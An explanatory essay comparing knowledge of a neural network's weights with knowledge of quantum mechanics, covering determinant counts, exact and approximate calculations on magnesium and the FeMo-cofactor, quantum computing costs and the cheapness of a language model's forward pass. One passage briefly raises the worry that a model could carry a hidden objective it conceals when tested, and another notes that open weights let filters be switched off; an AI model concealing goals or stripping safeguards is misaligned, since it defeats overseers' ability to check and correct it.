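# How knowing a neural network's weights differs from knowing the laws of quantum mechanics

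## What is fully known about a molecule and about a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognizers, produce their outputs. Researchers in the field can print out every number that determines what a network does, but they still cannot explain most of what it does. Some of them compare their position with that of physicists and chemists, who have known the laws governing atoms and molecules for about a century but cannot calculate most of chemistry from those laws. How far the comparison holds depends on what people know and don't know about a molecule and about a network.

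### The molecule

A law of nature, as the comparison uses the term, is a compact general rule that holds for every system of its kind and that nobody can change. For atoms and molecules the rule is the Schrödinger equation, which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. Chemists mostly use it in this form:

*Hψ = Eψ*

The wave function *ψ* assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the system's electrons, and the squared size of that number gives the probability of finding the electrons in that arrangement. The Hamiltonian *H* is the mathematical description of one particular system's energy. A wave function solves the equation if applying *H* to it gives the same wave function multiplied by a constant *E*, which is the system's energy in that state. The time-dependent form of the equation uses the same *H* to determine how *ψ* changes over time.

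Most systems have many solutions. The one with the lowest energy is the ground state, and chemists care about it most because the electrons of most molecules are in it at ordinary temperatures. Chemists can compare ground-state energies for different positions of the nuclei to work out how long a bond is, how hard it is to break, and how much heat a reaction gives off.

The Schrödinger equation contains no facts about a particular molecule, such as water or caffeine, until someone supplies that molecule's Hamiltonian. With the nuclei held still, water's Hamiltonian has 88 terms: ten for the kinetic energy of the ten electrons, thirty for the attraction between each electron and each of the three nuclei, forty-five for the repulsion between pairs of electrons, and three for the repulsion between pairs of nuclei. All of them follow from which nuclei are present, where they are, how many electrons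 there are, and physical constants that are the same for every molecule. A student can write out the full Hamiltonian in a few minutes.

Solving the equation is much harder. A hydrogen atom has a single electron, and its equation has an exact solution, with a ground state 13.6 electronvolts below the energy of a separated electron and proton. In helium, the repulsion between the two electrons makes each one's motion depend on the other's, and physicists have no comparable formula. In water, *ψ* depends on thirty coordinates, three for each of its ten electrons.

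Chemists therefore build the wave function out of simpler pieces. They choose a set of orbitals, which are wave functions for one electron at a time, and distribute the electrons over them. Each arrangement gives a determinant, and the exact solution for that set of orbitals is a weighted sum of all the determinants. Two electrons of opposite spin and two orbitals give four determinants, since each electron can occupy either orbital. The number of determinants grows very quickly with the size of the atom, and so does the computation needed for an exact answer.

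In April 1929, Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, began the paper *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems*, in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*, by stating that physicists now completely knew the laws needed for a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry. The only difficulty, Dirac wrote, was that applying these laws exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". Dirac then called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation. Dirac also set relativity aside as unimportant for ordinary chemistry. That was wrong for heavy elements (gold owes its colour to relativistic effects), but the correction comes from an equation Dirac had published the year before, so the claim that the laws were known still holds.

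### The network

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, build it up from a single unit, or neuron. The neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results together with one further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

*z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b*, then *a = f(z)*

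A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers and biases are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they determine what the network computes. The result *a* is the neuron's activation, an intermediate number that exists only while the network processes one input. The architecture is the number of neurons, the connections between them, and the choice of *f*. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

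Jurafsky and Martin's worked example is a network for "exclusive or", a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron of the early kind can compute it. Such a neuron divides the plane of possible inputs along a single straight line, and no straight line separates the two cases that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. A network with two neurons in a middle layer feeding one output neuron can compute the function.

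In the textbook's solution both middle neurons add the two inputs with weights of 1. Neuron A has a bias of 0 and neuron B a bias of −1. The output neuron takes A's activation times 1 plus B's activation times −2, with a bias of 0. That makes nine numbers in all, and these are the forward passes for every input there is:

| Input | A's activation | B's activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1, which ReLU turns into 0 | 0 |
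| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A counts the inputs that are 1, B is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and the output is A's count, minus 2 when both inputs are 1. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to weights or activations to see how it affects the output, confirms this explanation. Holding B's activation at zero changes the output for the input 1, 1 from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged.

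The textbook simply stipulates these nine numbers. In practice a learning rule finds them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what a deep learning system consists of: an architecture, a set of data, a task in the form of a score for how badly the network does on the data (the loss, *L*), and a rule for updating the weights. The usual rule is some version of gradient descent:

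*new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of L)*

The gradient measures how much the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly, and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training starts from random weights and repeats the step many times.

One training step can be worked out by hand. Suppose the weight from B to the output starts at −1 instead of −2. The input 1, 1 then gives 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, while the other three inputs give the right answers. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for this weight is the error times B's activation, 1 × 1 = 1. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to −1.1, and the output for 1, 1 falls to 0.9. If the other eight weights stay fixed, every further step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the weight approaches −2. Real training moves all the weights together and would probably settle on a different set of nine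 numbers that gives the same correct outputs. Many such sets exist. For instance, doubling the weights into A and halving the weight out of it changes no output.

Large language models use a more elaborate architecture, but the ingredients are similar. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of weights in the billions or even trillions. In the main phase of training, the model tries to predict the next word of a text trillions of times, and after each attempt the learning rule adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. At the end, the researchers have the weights, which are the equivalent of the nine numbers, but no equivalent of the sentence about counting.

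### The comparison as its users make it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "the strange science". (Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for causal mechanisms inside a network.) They point out that a network is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, and that researchers have its full specification before they start. Yet researchers mostly work like naturalists, making observations and conjectures and running experiments to refute them, rather than proving theorems as mathematicians do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a "peculiar reversal of the sciences", in which researchers start with the formal description and look for observations that make sense of it, whereas natural scientists start with observations and look for a formal description.

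Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what is missing using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a machine that processes information. For the small network above, the implementation level is the nine numbers and the multiplications, the algorithmic level is counting the ones and correcting when there are two, and the computational level is "exclusive or". Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that researchers know essentially everything about a large network at the implementation level. The variables that matter at the algorithmic level, called features, are generally neither neurons nor weights. Researchers have to propose that features exist and then test for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

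In a footnote, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly, can measure and move every atom at will, and sees subatomic particles with the naked eye. Quanta Magazine uses a neuroscientist with a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron to make the same point, that someone can have all the data and still have no explanation.

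This physicist is far better off than any real chemist. The chemist Dirac described knows the law and can write down the Hamiltonian, but cannot solve the equation exactly for most molecules. Nor can the chemist measure the answer, since no measurement can determine the unknown wave function of a single molecule. By contrast, a neural network's user can run it on any chosen input to get the output and record every activation.

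Interpretability researchers lack the kind of intermediate concepts that chemists had well before 1929, such as the bond, valence and the acid. None of these appears as a term in a Hamiltonian, but they gave chemists an algorithmic level of sorts. What chemists lacked was exact numbers, which interpretability researchers have. Simon and colleagues come closer to Dirac's wording when they write that the central obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity and not opacity, but they want a theory of how training proceeds, described through coarse averages. They expect questions about what a network's parts mean to remain with interpretability, which they liken to biology.

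Nobody has shown that good intermediate concepts exist for every network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this is an assumption. They call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. Part of their case treats understanding as compression. To understand something is to have a shorter description from which one could reproduce the observations or predict new ones, as a formula and a starting position reproduce a pendulum's swing. People must also be able to use the description. A zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities, which suggests that there is something to compress, but the compressed version may still be too long for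 a person to grasp.

None of this matters much for the two-neuron network, because four forward passes are enough to answer every question about its behaviour. A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so people want an explanation to provide two things that the weights alone have not. The first is a prediction of how the model will generalize, meaning what it will do on inputs it was not trained on. The second is assurance that the model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that shapes its behaviour but that it does not reveal when people ask about it or test for it.

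### What corresponds to what

A part-by-part comparison of a neural network and a molecule does not match the network's weights with the laws of quantum mechanics, although looser comparisons tend to.

| | Molecule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| General rule, the same for every system of the kind | Schrödinger equation | Arithmetic of the architecture: multiply, add, apply *f* |
| Description of one particular system | That molecule's Hamiltonian | That network's weights |
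| Momentary state | Wave function | Activations during one forward pass |
| Getting an answer | Solving the equation | Running a forward pass |
| Origin of the particular description | Follows from the nuclei and the number of electrons | Comes out of training by the learning rule |

The small network shows why the weights belong in the second row. If the weight from B to the output is −1 instead of −2, the network computes "or" (0, 1, 1, 1). If the weight from A is 0 and the weight from B is 1, it computes "and" (0, 0, 0, 1). The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, as the Schrödinger equation is the same for water and ammonia. Only the numbers that describe the particular system change. The architecture without weights doesn't determine which of the three functions the network computes, just as the Schrödinger equation gives no facts about water without water's Hamiltonian.

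Knowledge of the Schrödinger equation applies to every molecule, whereas knowledge of one model's weights covers only that model. When its developer trains a successor, researchers start again with new weights, and whatever they found in the old model is at best a good guess about the new one. Such guesses may still be fairly reliable. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different architectures and training data often develop similar internal representations, though they add that nobody yet knows how widely this holds and that the result depends on how one measures similarity.

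A network's weights are more like a molecule's Hamiltonian than like a physical law, but the comparison is still loose. The 88 terms in water's Hamiltonian follow from a few facts. Nobody has a comparably short recipe for a language model's weights, since the known recipe includes all the training data and the computation performed on them. Each part of a Hamiltonian also has a meaning that a chemist can state before calculating anything, such as the attraction between an electron and the oxygen nucleus. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws this contrast for scientific models in general: variables in the traditional languages of science have meanings that can in principle be stated independently of the calculation, whereas a network's individual parameters generally have no simple scientific interpretation. Together, the parameters specify a transformation from inputs to outputs,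 but the regularities behind it stay implicit. For example, doubling one weight and halving another can leave the output unchanged, which is one reason a weight means little by itself.

The first row is imperfect too. Engineers choose an architecture and can choose another one next year, which nobody can do with quantum mechanics.

Simon and colleagues study training, so they separate laws from states differently. They treat the learning rule as the "equations of motion" and the weights as a position in the space of all possible weights. Gradients move this position as forces move an object. On that reading the weights are a state, and it is doubtful that something produced by training could serve as a law. The two readings are compatible, because the learning rule governs how the weights change during training, and after training the weights stay fixed and determine the output of every forward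 pass.

### Who can read the weights

Anyone who knows which nuclei a molecule contains and where they are can write down its Hamiltonian, and no company can withhold it. A neural network's weights are stored in a file, and whoever trained the network decides who gets a copy, so only some researchers can read every weight, and only for some models.

A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download that file, and closed if outsiders can only send it inputs and receive outputs. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods, which include every kind of intervention, use the model's weights and activations. Anyone with the hardware can use both on an open-weight model, but white-box work on a closed model is mainly limited to the developer and people to whom it gives access.

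Models also differ in how open they are. As the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* explains, a developer can release the code that runs a model and keep the weights, or release the weights with little documentation. Developers usually withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, though it also mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that published its model's weights, data and training code. When Simon and colleagues write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, they describe the view of someone who ran the training. A person who downloads a typical open-weight model gets the final weights but cannot inspect the training data or retrace the training.

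The most capable public models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the companies may have had private models at these levels even earlier.

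A lag of three months is short enough that outsiders can do serious white-box research on models close to the public frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research as one benefit of open weights. It also lists the drawback that anyone who can change any part of a model for an experiment can retrain it for harmful uses or switch off the filters around it.

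## A magnesium atom and an enzyme's metal cluster: what it costs to apply a known law

Chemists can easily write down the Hamiltonian of a magnesium atom. In the simple form in which water's has 88 terms, it has 90: twelve for the electrons' kinetic energy, twelve for their attraction to the nucleus, and sixty-six for the repulsion between pairs of electrons. Yet in 2025, calculating the atom's ground-state energy with even a limited set of orbitals took a supercomputer most of a working day.

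### Counting determinants

The cost comes from the number of determinants. Chemists count in spin orbitals, which are orbitals with the electron's spin fixed as up or down, so each ordinary orbital supplies two. The Pauli exclusion principle allows at most one electron in each. With *n* electrons and *m* spin orbitals, the first electron can go into any of *m* places, the second into any of the remaining *m* − 1, and so on down to *m* − *n* + 1 for the last. Electrons are identical, so the *n*! orders in which they could fill the same places all give the same determinant. Dividing by *n*! leaves the binomial coefficient "*m* choose *n*":

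*number of determinants = m! / (n! (m − n)!)*

Two electrons in two ordinary orbitals, which make four spin orbitals, give six determinants. The electrons have opposite spins in four of them, both spins are up in one, and both are down in the last.

The largest exact calculation on magnesium placed its 12 electrons in 100 spin orbitals. There are "100 choose 12" ways to do this, or about 1.05 × 10¹⁵. Adding two more electrons to the same orbitals would multiply that number by 42. Larger molecules have more electrons and also need more orbitals, so in practice the number grows even faster.

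Solving the Schrödinger equation in this form means finding the coefficients of all the determinants in the sum at once. The Hamiltonian becomes a table with one row and one column per determinant, and for magnesium this table would have 10³⁰ entries. The solver avoids writing it out by starting from a guessed list of coefficients, applying the Hamiltonian to it, using the remaining error to work out a correction, and repeating until the energy stops changing. The Hamiltonian contains no interaction among more than two electrons at a time, so most entries are zero, which reduces the computation.

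### The magnesium calculation

In *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the magnesium calculation on 1,500 nodes of Perlmutter, an American supercomputer. A single list of coefficients would fill about 16 petabytes, and the solver needed seven such lists, or 112 petabytes. The team sorted the determinants into categories and skipped those that contributed nothing, which reduced the total to 457 terabytes. The run took 8.6 hours and seven rounds of correction, with the last round taking five hours.

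The result was an energy of −199.973455 hartrees. A hartree, the atomic unit of energy, is about 627.5 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Shayit and colleagues show that their figure is within 0.000007 hartrees, or about 0.004 kcal/mol, of the exact answer. Chemists usually aim for an error of at most 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five.

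"Exact" here means exact for the chosen 100 spin orbitals. Electrons move through continuous space, so a complete description would need infinitely many orbitals. For a magnesium ion that has lost its two outer electrons, Shayit and colleagues solved the problem in sets of 36, 68 and 118 spin orbitals, then extrapolated to an infinite set. The number of determinants grew from 254 million in the smallest set to 97.5 trillion in the largest.

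Exact calculations passed a billion determinants in 1990, a trillion in 2024 and a quadrillion in 2025. Another thousandfold increase would not quite be enough to add four more electrons in the same 100 spin orbitals. Running a neural network involves no comparable computational burden.

### Leaving out most of the determinants

The calculation that passed a trillion determinants was on propane, a molecule of three carbon and eight hydrogen atoms, in the smallest usable set of orbitals. It ran on 256 computer nodes for almost five days. In *Go Green*, Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024) estimated the same energy on a single node in a little over three hours. Their method starts from one determinant and adds only those that lower the energy most. It used 16 million determinants, about one in 80,000 of the full set, and an extrapolation to account for the rest. The result was within about a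 millionth of a hartree of the exact energy.

Coupled cluster theory exploits a different regularity. It usually starts from a Hartree–Fock calculation, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others and so needs only a single determinant, *ψ₀*. It then writes the wave function as

*ψ = e^T ψ₀ = (1 + T + T²/2 + …) ψ₀*

where *T* moves electrons from occupied orbitals into empty ones. If *T* moves only pairs, the *T²*/2 term already covers two pairs moving independently, so the chemist gets many four-electron rearrangements without any new unknowns. This works well because electrons mostly avoid each other two at a time. Chemists can then let *T* move three electrons together, then four, and the method becomes exact once it covers them all. For propane, Loos and colleagues list errors of 0.85 kcal/mol with singles and doubles, 0.11 with triples and 0.0015 with quadruples.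 The first two calculations took seconds.

Propane is an easy case because its electrons fill the lowest orbitals in pairs, which makes the choice of starting determinant, *ψ₀*, obvious. Coupled cluster theory is much less reliable when nobody knows which determinant to start from.

### Ranking the states of the FeMo-cofactor

Some soil bacteria use the enzyme nitrogenase to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants can use. The reaction takes place at the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulfur and one carbon. Crystallographers have located all the cluster's atoms, so chemists can write down its Hamiltonian.

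*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model of the cluster with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. Those orbitals give 152 spin orbitals, so the binomial formula gives about 3 × 10³⁶ determinants, more than 10²¹ times as many as for magnesium.

The cluster also has no obvious starting determinant. Each iron atom has four or five unpaired electrons and behaves like a small magnet that points up or down. Zhai and colleagues considered the 35 arrangements (7 choose 3) in which three of the seven irons point opposite to the other four. For each arrangement, they counted 18 ways to choose which three irons carry an extra electron. Each extra electron can sit in any of five orbitals, which gives 5³ = 125 possibilities. The total is 35 × 18 × 125 = 78,750 configurations.

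Zhai and colleagues found that each low-energy state lies close to a single such configuration, whereas chemists had suspected that the ground state might be an intricate mixture of many. Many of these low-energy states have nearly the same energy, and the task was then mainly to rank them.

Zhai and colleagues ran Hartree–Fock calculations from all 78,750 starting points and kept the 24 lowest states for each spin arrangement, 840 in all. They ranked these using coupled cluster calculations with single and double excitations, then included triple excitations for 12 to 24 states per arrangement. They ran the most computationally demanding calculations on only three states. Throughout, they let spin-up and spin-down electrons have different orbitals and treated each spin pattern as fixed. A real cluster's spins are not fixed, but Zhai and colleagues expect the resulting error to be below 1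 kcal/mol.

As a check, they also used a second method, the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG). It puts the orbitals in a row and gives each one four matrices, one for each way of occupying it: empty, spin up, spin down or both. Multiplying the matrices that match a determinant's occupations, in order along the row, gives that determinant's coefficient. The size of the matrices, *D*, limits how entangled the electrons on either side of a cut in the row can be, meaning how far the state of one side depends on that of the other. With *D* = 18,000, the largest value Zhai and colleagues used, the matrices hold at most about 10¹¹ numbers, in place of 10³⁶ coefficients. By the variational principle, the average energy of any trial wave function is at or above the true ground-state energy, so a lower DMRG energy is always closer to the true one.

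Both methods relied on extrapolation. Zhai and colleagues fitted a curve to the DMRG energies from twelve values of *D* between 5,000 and 16,000 and extended it to infinite *D*, which gave −22,140.4101 hartrees. They could run coupled cluster with quadruples only on parts of the model, up to 54 orbitals, so they extrapolated to the full 76 and estimated the remaining contributions from a smaller molecule with two iron atoms. This gave −22,140.4111 hartrees. The two energies differ by about 0.6 kcal/mol, out of a total of nearly 14 million.

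Two methods with different weaknesses agree, which is good evidence, but no theory guarantees either extrapolation. Zhai and colleagues therefore also give a more cautious range of ±1.25 kcal/mol. The strict upper bound from their largest DMRG run is almost 9 kcal/mol above their estimate. They calculate that narrowing this gap to 1 kcal/mol without extrapolating would take *D* ≈ 393,000 and about four billion processor-core hours, compared with the 2.8 million they used for DMRG. The energies of the three final candidates are too close together to tell which is the ground state.

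### What the model leaves out

The model allows electrons to rearrange only among 76 orbitals. It replaces the surrounding protein with a uniform medium and holds every atom still, although the cluster and the protein move constantly in the real enzyme. It covers only the resting state, before any nitrogen binds.

Zhai and colleagues tested some of these omissions with less computationally intensive methods. They simulated the protein's motion for 300 nanoseconds and put the average electric field from that simulation into the model. In a separate calculation, they enlarged the set of orbitals to 404. The same three families of spin arrangements stayed lowest in energy each time. However, the less intensive method can misplace states by about 5 kcal/mol, which is more than the gap of about 1.6 kcal/mol between the two lowest spin arrangements in the larger model.

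In *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers, 2026), Garnet Chan, the senior chemist on the project, calls its target, the total energy of a model, a highly artificial thing to compute, because chemistry depends on energy differences between arrangements. The usual proposal for how nitrogenase works has eight intermediate steps and remains unproven. So chemists have the law, the positions of the atoms and now a good estimate of one energy, but they still do not know how the enzyme makes ammonia.

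In November 2026 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, for another calculation on the enzyme's metal cluster. Swayne (2026), in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*, reports that the team tuned its code for two machines capable of a billion billion operations per second. 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, a report for the newspaper *China Science Daily*, writes that the work covers not only the resting state but also intermediates of the reaction, which the chemical question concerns.

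### Hard in general, easier in most cases

Computer scientists have asked whether any method could find every ground-state energy quickly. They study the local Hamiltonian problem. Its input is a Hamiltonian whose terms each involve only a few particles, and two energies *a* and *b*, with *b* larger than *a* by a margin that is not too small. The task is to decide whether the ground-state energy is at most *a* or at least *b*, given that one of the two is true.

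Alexei Kitaev proved that this problem is QMA-complete. QMA is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be proved with a quantum state that a quantum computer can check quickly. "Complete" means that the problem is in QMA and every other QMA problem can be translated into it, so a fast method for this one would solve them all. Most experts believe no such method exists, even for quantum computers.

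O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*, extended the result to electrons that repel each other electrically, with a fixed number of electrons and a fixed set of orbitals. They also showed that even finding the best single determinant, the Hartree–Fock task, is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions an ordinary computer can check quickly.

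Their proof uses artificial orbitals, though, rather than a real molecule. It needs no nuclei, and the difficulty comes from the shapes of the orbitals, which no chemist would choose. O'Gorman and colleagues do not settle whether the problem stays hard when nuclei at fixed positions exert the only outside force on the electrons, or when the orbitals suit the system.

Completeness also concerns only the worst cases. If the experts are right, no fast method handles every input, but one may still handle nearly all the inputs anyone cares about. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) notes that a worst-case result shows that a wall exists but gives no "indication of the distance from the wall". *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018) gives the example of checking whether a proposed description of electron pairs could come from any real wave function.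 This problem is QMA-complete, yet methods without guarantees produce useful results for it in many cases.

Chan attributes the gap to the atoms in most molecules being nearly separate. "To a good approximation, you and I are not entangled," Chan says in New Quantum Era's *Quantum Chemistry's Classical Limits with Garnet Chan*, and chemists think of atoms in much the same way. Where entanglement is weak, a short description of the wave function is enough. Chan conjectures that ordinary methods converge quickly from a good starting state. Finding that state is NP-hard in general, and for the FeMo-cofactor it took the 78,750 trials.

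The number of determinants is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. An earlier model of the FeMo-cofactor had 54 orbitals, and its inventors proposed it as a task for future quantum computers. Microsoft's *New paper suggests quantum computers will address problems* announced that a quantum computer could reveal how nitrogenase works. Chan's group then solved the model with standard methods in a few hours on a laptop. The model's ground state had no unpaired electrons, so it lacked the feature that makes the real cluster difficult.

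In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they applied one method to several molecules. The calculation for a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals took 30 core-days (a core-day is one processor core running for a day). For a cluster of four iron and four sulfur atoms with only 36 orbitals, a run of 824 core-days still missed the accuracy target.

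### What a quantum computer would change

A quantum computer could hold the wave function of the 76-orbital model in 152 qubits (quantum bits), one per spin orbital, instead of 10³⁶ stored numbers. The standard procedure, phase estimation, prepares an approximate ground state and measures its energy. The chance of getting the true ground-state energy equals the squared overlap between the prepared state and the true ground state. The smaller the overlap, the more repetitions are needed, and with no overlap the procedure never gives the ground-state energy.

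So the quantum computer would still need the chemists' knowledge of where to start, but a rough guess would do. Chan thinks the main gain would be reliability, because a good starting state gives an energy with a known error, and extrapolation does not. An exponential gain in speed is less certain, because it would require molecules for which a good starting state is easy to find but improving on it is exponentially hard for ordinary computers. Chan knows of no convincing evidence that such molecules exist.

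The machines would also have to correct their own errors, which takes many physical qubits for each usable one. Koh and colleagues estimate that the FeMo-cofactor model would need between 6 and 16 million physical qubits and about 1.4 days. They compared costs for seven models, assuming an optimistic price of $7,000 an hour for the whole quantum machine. Ordinary computers were cheaper for six of them. For the FeMo-cofactor, the result depends on how one extrapolates the ordinary computer's workload, and the break-even price ranges from $721 to $12,114 an hour.

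Estimates of quantum running times vary with the assumed hardware. Zhai and colleagues cite an estimate of 8.6 hours for the same model. The prize-winning Chinese calculation took 105 minutes, about a fifth of the best projected quantum time according to Hefei Evening News' *USTC Joint Team Wins Supercomputing Award* (2026).

### When an approximation fails

These successes are the kind Dirac hoped for. Each approximate method relies on a regularity: electrons avoid each other mainly in pairs, distant parts of a molecule are barely entangled, or each of a cluster's low-energy states is close to a single determinant. These regularities hold for many molecules, but the general law does not guarantee that they will hold for a new one.

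Density functional theory, the common method that needs the least computation, can mislead. It calculates the energy from the density of the electrons, using a formula called a functional. An exact functional exists, but nobody has it in usable form, so chemists choose among approximations that work well on familiar molecules. Zhai and colleagues report that the ranking of the FeMo-cofactor's spin arrangements changes with the functional. Most earlier studies of this kind did not find the family called BS8 among the low-energy states, so researchers left it out when they interpreted experiments. In the 76-orbital model, the more accurate methods give BS8 about the same energy as the previously favoured family.

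More accurate methods can fail too, and with less warning. Koh and colleagues rechecked published DMRG energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the body. For one model, their method gave an energy 31.8 thousandths of a hartree (about 20 kcal/mol) lower than the published value. By the variational principle, the published value was therefore too high by at least that much.

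When Koh and colleagues ran DMRG, they reproduced both values. From one starting point the calculation settled at the published energy, and from another it settled at the lower one. Both runs had finished by the usual test, with the energy changing by only about two billionths of a hartree per round. The matrices were large enough to represent the better state, but the first run got stuck in a different state, whose wave function had almost no overlap with the correct one. Koh and colleagues recommend varying the starting point and the order of the orbitals, and trusting a result only when independently optimized methods agree.

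James Whitfield, one of O'Gorman's co-authors, doubts that the FeMo-cofactor result shows much about other molecules. In Quantum Zeitgeist's *Complex Nitrogenase Reaction Solved With Classical Methods*, he says that twenty years of effort can solve any single problem, and that solving one molecule doesn't show whether the solution transfers to others. Chan can point to iron–sulfur clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, where a similar strategy has worked each time. That is good evidence that it will work for the next cluster in the series, but much weaker evidence that it will work for other molecules. The P450 model with the largest error had only 23 orbitals, and chemists expected DMRG to be accurate at that size.

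## One run of a language model: how cheap and how exact it is

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, it makes one forward pass for each new token. The pass gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, and the program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. The program keeps the intermediate results for the earlier text, so each later pass processes only the newest token.

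### Counting the operations

As in the small "exclusive or" network, each weight in a large model takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for writing computer code, derives the cost from this:

*operations per token ≈ 2 × number of weights*

An open model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, ran a model of this size on a single graphics processor (GPU) and requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Generating all the answers took 26 seconds and about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 60 trillion a second. By comparison, calculating one energy of a magnesium atom took 1,500 supercomputer nodes 8.6 hours.

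Real requests are longer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites usage data from late 2025 in which the average prompt had about 5,400 tokens and the average answer about 600. At 16 billion operations per token, such a request needs about 10¹⁴ operations.

The rule leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. *CWM* derives the average number of operations this part adds to each token's forward pass as 2 × text length × width × number of layers. The width is how many numbers per token pass from one layer to the next. A typical model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a text of 1,000 tokens adds about 260 million operations per token, less than 2% of the total. At about 61,000 tokens, this part of attention takes as many operations as the weights do. Over a whole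 text, its operations grow with the square of the text's length, which means a lot of computation for very long texts but is far from exponential growth.

Some models use only part of their weights for each token. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Mixtral 8×7B, which divides most of its weights into eight blocks called experts and uses two of them at a time. Only the active weights count towards the amount of computation, so a model with 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active, needs about 44 billion operations per token.

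The difference from an exact quantum calculation is clearest when both systems double in size. The table compares the 8-billion-weight model and the magnesium calculation with versions half and twice as large. The doubled magnesium calculation corresponds to two atoms, each with the same orbitals as the original atom.

| Size | Weights | Operations per token | Electrons in spin orbitals | Determinants |
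|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 billion | 8 billion | 6 in 50 | 16 million |
| Original | 8 billion | 16 billion | 12 in 100 | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ |
| Double | 16 billion | 32 billion | 24 in 200 | about 6 × 10³⁰ |

Doubling the network doubles the cost. Doubling the quantum system roughly squares the number of determinants.

Some chemistry calculations also take little compute, such as the coupled cluster runs on propane. However, *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) notes that chemists often run such methods without being sure of reaching a given accuracy. A forward pass involves no such trade-off between compute and accuracy.

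Even an accurate approximation can be too slow if a chemist needs to compute many energies. In *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, Chan (2024) gives the example of calculating how strongly a drug binds to a protein. This requires simulating about 100 nanoseconds of the atoms' motion, which means computing roughly 100 million energies. To finish in a day, the computer would have about a millisecond for each energy, and standard quantum methods take longer than that.

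### The run is the system itself

A calculation on a magnesium atom simulates something that exists separately, so it can be wrong about the atom, for instance because 100 spin orbitals are too few. When a researcher downloads a language model and runs a forward pass, they are running the same system that answers other people's questions, not a simulation of it, so there is no modelling error to estimate.

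A chemist can also run the real system by mixing the chemicals and waiting. Soil bacteria carry out the nitrogenase reaction all the time without anyone computing it. But an experiment yields only the few quantities that instruments can measure, and calculations of the rest are approximate. A forward pass produces both the real output and every activation along the way, and the researcher can rerun it from the same starting point with one thing changed.

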